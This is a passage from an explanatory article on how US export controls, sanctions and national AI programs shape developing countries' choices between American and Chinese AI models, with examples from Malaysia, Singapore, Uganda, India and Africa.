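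The program is not well suited to reducing DeepSeek's share where it is largest, because sanctions or export controls restrict sales of advanced American technology to China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran. It could have more effect in Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, but a government's purchase of an American data center doesn't change which chatbot students use. Removing legal barriers might do more, as Gemini's arrival in Syria suggests.

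American controls can also hinder American exports. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. According to eWeek, Smith warned that customers were worried about "an insufficient supply of critical American AI technology" and might turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

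The problem returned in 2026, when the government made abrupt export-control moves affecting Anthropic and OpenAI, as Stan (2026) describes in *Brad Smith*. Smith called the approach "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in an interview with Fortune's Nolan (2026). Microsoft has an interest in fewer restrictions, but his point also matters to foreign buyers. A hospital network in Nigeria would take a risk by building on an American model if Washington could suddenly restrict access to it.

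The US government has also put pressure on Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post editorial *US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026) accuses American officials of "trotting out tired accusations and threatening sanctions". The newspaper is not a neutral source, because Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, bought it in 2016. Sanctions could make it riskier for a foreign company to pay DeepSeek for its service, but they would not remove model weights that people have already downloaded.

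### How developing countries see the choice

Openly choosing Chinese technology can be awkward for a government, as Malaysia found in May 2025. Its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips anywhere could break American export rules. Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company and did not have the government's endorsement.

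Using both American and Chinese models is often easier than using only one country's. AI Singapore, a government-backed program, makes models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It built earlier versions on American models and based a 2025 version on Qwen, a Chinese model. The developer of Uganda's Sunflower farming service has also used models from both countries.

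The economist Diana Choyleva argues that using AI widely may matter more to Asia than having the smartest new model (*China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it*, 2026). If so, a model that is several months behind the best but cheap and easy to adapt could be the better choice for many companies, which would favor open-weight models from both the US and China.

India has the strongest reasons to build its own AI. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued and Microsoft restored the services within days, but the case showed that a foreign supplier could cut off a large Indian company over a law India had not passed. In Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026), Natasha Crampton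 argues that countries can have control over AI while working with foreign partners, an approach that lets Microsoft keep selling to them.

The Indian government is spending about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years on its national AI mission, which includes cheap computing for local companies. In February 2026, one of these companies, Sarvam AI, introduced two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. While supporting local models, India has also planned to host DeepSeek's.

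Few other developing countries can afford this approach. India's five-year budget is less than a tenth of what DeepSeek reportedly raised in one funding round, and most African governments have far less to spend. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, African leaders proposed sharing the cost through a $60 billion fund of public, private and charitable money for computing, training and local AI companies.
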